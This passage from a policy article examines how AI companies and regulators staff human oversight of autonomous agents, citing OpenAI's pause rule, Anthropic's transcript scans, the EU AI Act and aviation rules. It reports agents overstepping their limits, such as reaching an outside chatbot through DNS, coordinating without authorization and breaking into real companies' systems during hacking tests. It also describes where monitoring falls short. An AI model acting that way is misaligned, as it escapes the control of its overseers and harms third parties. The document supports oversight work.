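An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the monitor flags it, which is far too long if the agent is deleting a database. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself.

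On June 27, the on-call staff let ExploitGym keep running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue. They might have thought they had one, because a hacking alert during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as false. Security analysts would call such an alert a benign trigger, not a false alarm. OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between the two, and responders who treat them as the same could dismiss a serious alert.

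Even when a person reviews an alert quickly, stopping the agent can take hours. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. The monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The alert may not have been severe enough to trigger the pause rule, or the rule may not have existed yet.

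OpenAI's other main change is to unify its incident response by adding a procedure for misaligned agents to its existing incident plan. The company found that agents' misbehavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding can require several specialist teams. The procedure will define which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which one OpenAI team saw in late May. It will also specify which teams must respond, who can pause activity or isolate systems, and who approves a restart.

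This would fill the worst gaps in the July response, but in August OpenAI had still only promised much of it, and it hasn't published which jobs have the power to stop or restart a run. The plan also has no staffing numbers. Outsiders can't tell how many people share on-call duty, whether they have other work while on call, or what they tell the person who takes over. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the company's safeguards, but neither watches agents.

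### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several checks on the agents that the company's employees use. Software reviews agents' activity after the fact, other software blocks some actions as they happen, and code changes go through review.

People could do little of this reading themselves, as a search Anthropic made this summer shows. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person would need more than 70 years of full-time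 work to spend a minute on each of those.

The search found the known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots. The way Anthropic found its fourth incident, which dates from January, is less reassuring. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

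In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

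Those examples remain unpublished, so nobody else can check this judgment or learn from what went wrong. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic does disclose some failures itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

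Google has published less about the people involved in oversight. It took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents the companies use internally. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety review before some large internal deployments. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and it doesn't set out monitoring duties or a shift schedule for staff.

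In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, must not evade oversight, and must fail a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft wasn't yet training models on the draft and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

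The draft is a code for models, and an oversight team also needs one for people. A model that accepts shutdown makes Marek's pause button more reliable, but he still needs his company's permission to press it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new chapters in the company's internal standard for staff. They separate the duties of those who develop AI from the duties of those who deploy it, with safeguards that account for what agents can do.

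No AI company appears to have published how many people handle alerts about its agents, how long their shifts last, or how they hand over work to the next shift. Public information suggests that software does nearly all the monitoring and people respond to its alerts.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 mainly covers the deployer's staff. Both articles apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

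Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements all apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

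Article 14 also contains the Act's only rule about how many people must check a system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a train station with a list of missing people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. The system's logs must identify the people who checked the match.

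The word "separately" matters because two people who rely on each other may catch no more mistakes than one. But the Act doesn't say whether the second person may see the first one's answer, so a deployer could have both people look at the same screen a minute apart and argue that it had complied.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. Because overseers must have authority, a company that used an agent to rank job applicants couldn't forbid its overseer to overrule the ranking.

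The same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources and activities, so lawmakers deliberately left team structure open. The Act sets no limit on how many agents one person can oversee. A company could put one well-trained person in charge of a thousand, though a court might eventually decide that this person couldn't really monitor them.

None of these duties applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and lawmakers agreed on in 2026 delayed them. The articles now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

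### Which agents count as high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies agents as high-risk by their purpose, regardless of how autonomous they are. It covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The same agent can be high-risk when it screens job applicants and fall outside the high-risk rules when it writes software for a week without supervision. Some listed systems are exempt because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

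Ines's migration is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, even though a mistake could put wrong charges on thousands of bills. The articles probably wouldn't have covered ExploitGym either, because the Act excludes most research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and attack. A voluntary EU code of practice adds that they should assign people responsibility for these risks and give them adequate resources, but it lets the companies decide what is adequate.

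### Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organization that uses agents. It recommends limiting an agent's access before the agent starts work and dividing responsibility among leaders, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends deciding when an agent needs a person's approval, for example before an irreversible action.

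Singapore's framework goes further than the EU Act in addressing whether oversight stays effective over time. It recommends training people to recognize common failures and regularly auditing whether their reviews are still effective. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, which suggests that this is good advice. But the framework sets no pass mark for the audits and no limit on how many approvals one person should handle.

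In spring 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, restrict what agents can access and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The British government's AI Playbook (2025) tells government departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires US federal agencies to train the people who oversee high-impact AI.

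California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual because it covers how AI companies use their own models internally. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They can meet this requirement by describing software, without saying who is on duty.

Congress was still gathering evidence in the fall. At a September 30 Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

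### How aviation regulates the same things

Rules for air traffic controllers are much more specific. The table compares them with the rules and plans for AI.

| Question | Air traffic control | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is qualified? | Controllers need a certificate or license and must qualify for the particular place where they work. In Europe, that local qualification lasts three years at most. | The EU will require competence and training, but no license or exam. |
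| How long can someone work? | In the US, up to 10 hours in a row, with a full day off every week. | No limit |
| When must they take a break? | In the UK, after two hours at most, for at least 30 minutes. | No rule |
| How do they hand over? | In the US, with a checklist, a conversation and a definite moment when responsibility passes. | No rule |
| How many people must be on duty? | Mostly a local decision | Two people must confirm certain biometric matches in the EU. Otherwise there is no rule. |
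| Who can stop things? | Controllers can hold or turn away aircraft themselves. | The EU will require overseers to be able to stop a high-risk system. At OpenAI, people paged about severe alerts may end an experiment. |
| Who can restart them? | Local procedures decide | OpenAI is defining this but hasn't published it. |

Aviation's rules are weakest on staffing too. A specific staffing rule helps only if managers can't quietly waive it. Supervisors at Reagan National were free to merge controller positions before the 2025 collision, and the Zurich control center had relaxed its two-controller rule before the 2002 collision.

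Aviation regulators also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Air traffic controllers do broadly similar work at every facility, and investigators have studied accidents for decades. One AI oversight team may watch a billing migration while another supervises thousands of agents in a hacking test, so a sensible watch length for one could be useless for the other.

EU aviation law shows how a regulator can require limits on working hours without setting the numbers itself. Each air traffic control provider must set its own maximum hours, maximum time without a break and minimum rest, and must consult its controllers about the roster. This lets providers fit the limits to their traffic.

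### Should the law fix these details?

One argument for binding rules is that companies have incentives to skimp on oversight. They can neglect safety to meet release dates, as OpenAI reportedly did, and a company that pays for a second person on watch has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Companies can also change voluntary plans without notice. A legal minimum would make it harder to blame the person on watch for failures caused by an impossible workload.

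Secrecy strengthens this argument, because the public can't know whether other companies' unpublished records would look better or worse than Anthropic's. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the related complaint that OpenAI's report doesn't settle what standards and governance the rest of the industry should adopt.

Opponents can reply that nobody knows what the right standards are. If a law allowed ten agents per person, regulators would have to decide whether an agent with fifty subagents counts as one. The limit would also be too strict for agents that draft reports and far too loose for agents that move money. Rules can also become outdated, as Waymo's confirmation checks did. Waymo could change its rule in weeks, but the EU needed most of a year just to change some dates. It changed them partly because the technical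 standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

Rushed regulation is also a risk. A panelist quoted by SANS, a security training organization, described an AI hacking incident as a failure of testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix, and warned against setting policy "at panic speed". A staffing law written in August 2026 might have led OpenAI to assign more people to monitor its agents when it most needed a better-isolated server. Companies could also meet a headcount rule cheaply by hiring inexperienced people to watch dashboards.

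The objections are convincing against fixed numbers but much weaker against requiring companies to set and disclose their own limits. A regulator could require any company running agents that might cause serious harm to write down who can stop and restart them, how long a shift can last, how many agents one person covers, and what the software does if nobody answers. The company would record each time it broke its own limits and report serious incidents, including the staffing at the time. After a few years, regulators would have the evidence they now lack for setting minimums.

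A careless company could still set itself lenient limits, so the regulator would need the power to reject them. Publishing some details, such as exactly what triggers an alert, could help agents or attackers avoid detection, so companies could give those details to the regulator in confidence. The number of people on duty is harder to justify keeping secret. OpenAI would have to state how many people can answer a page at five o'clock on a Sunday morning. Ines's team could fill in its form in an afternoon because it has already decided who restarts an agent and what happens at midnight.
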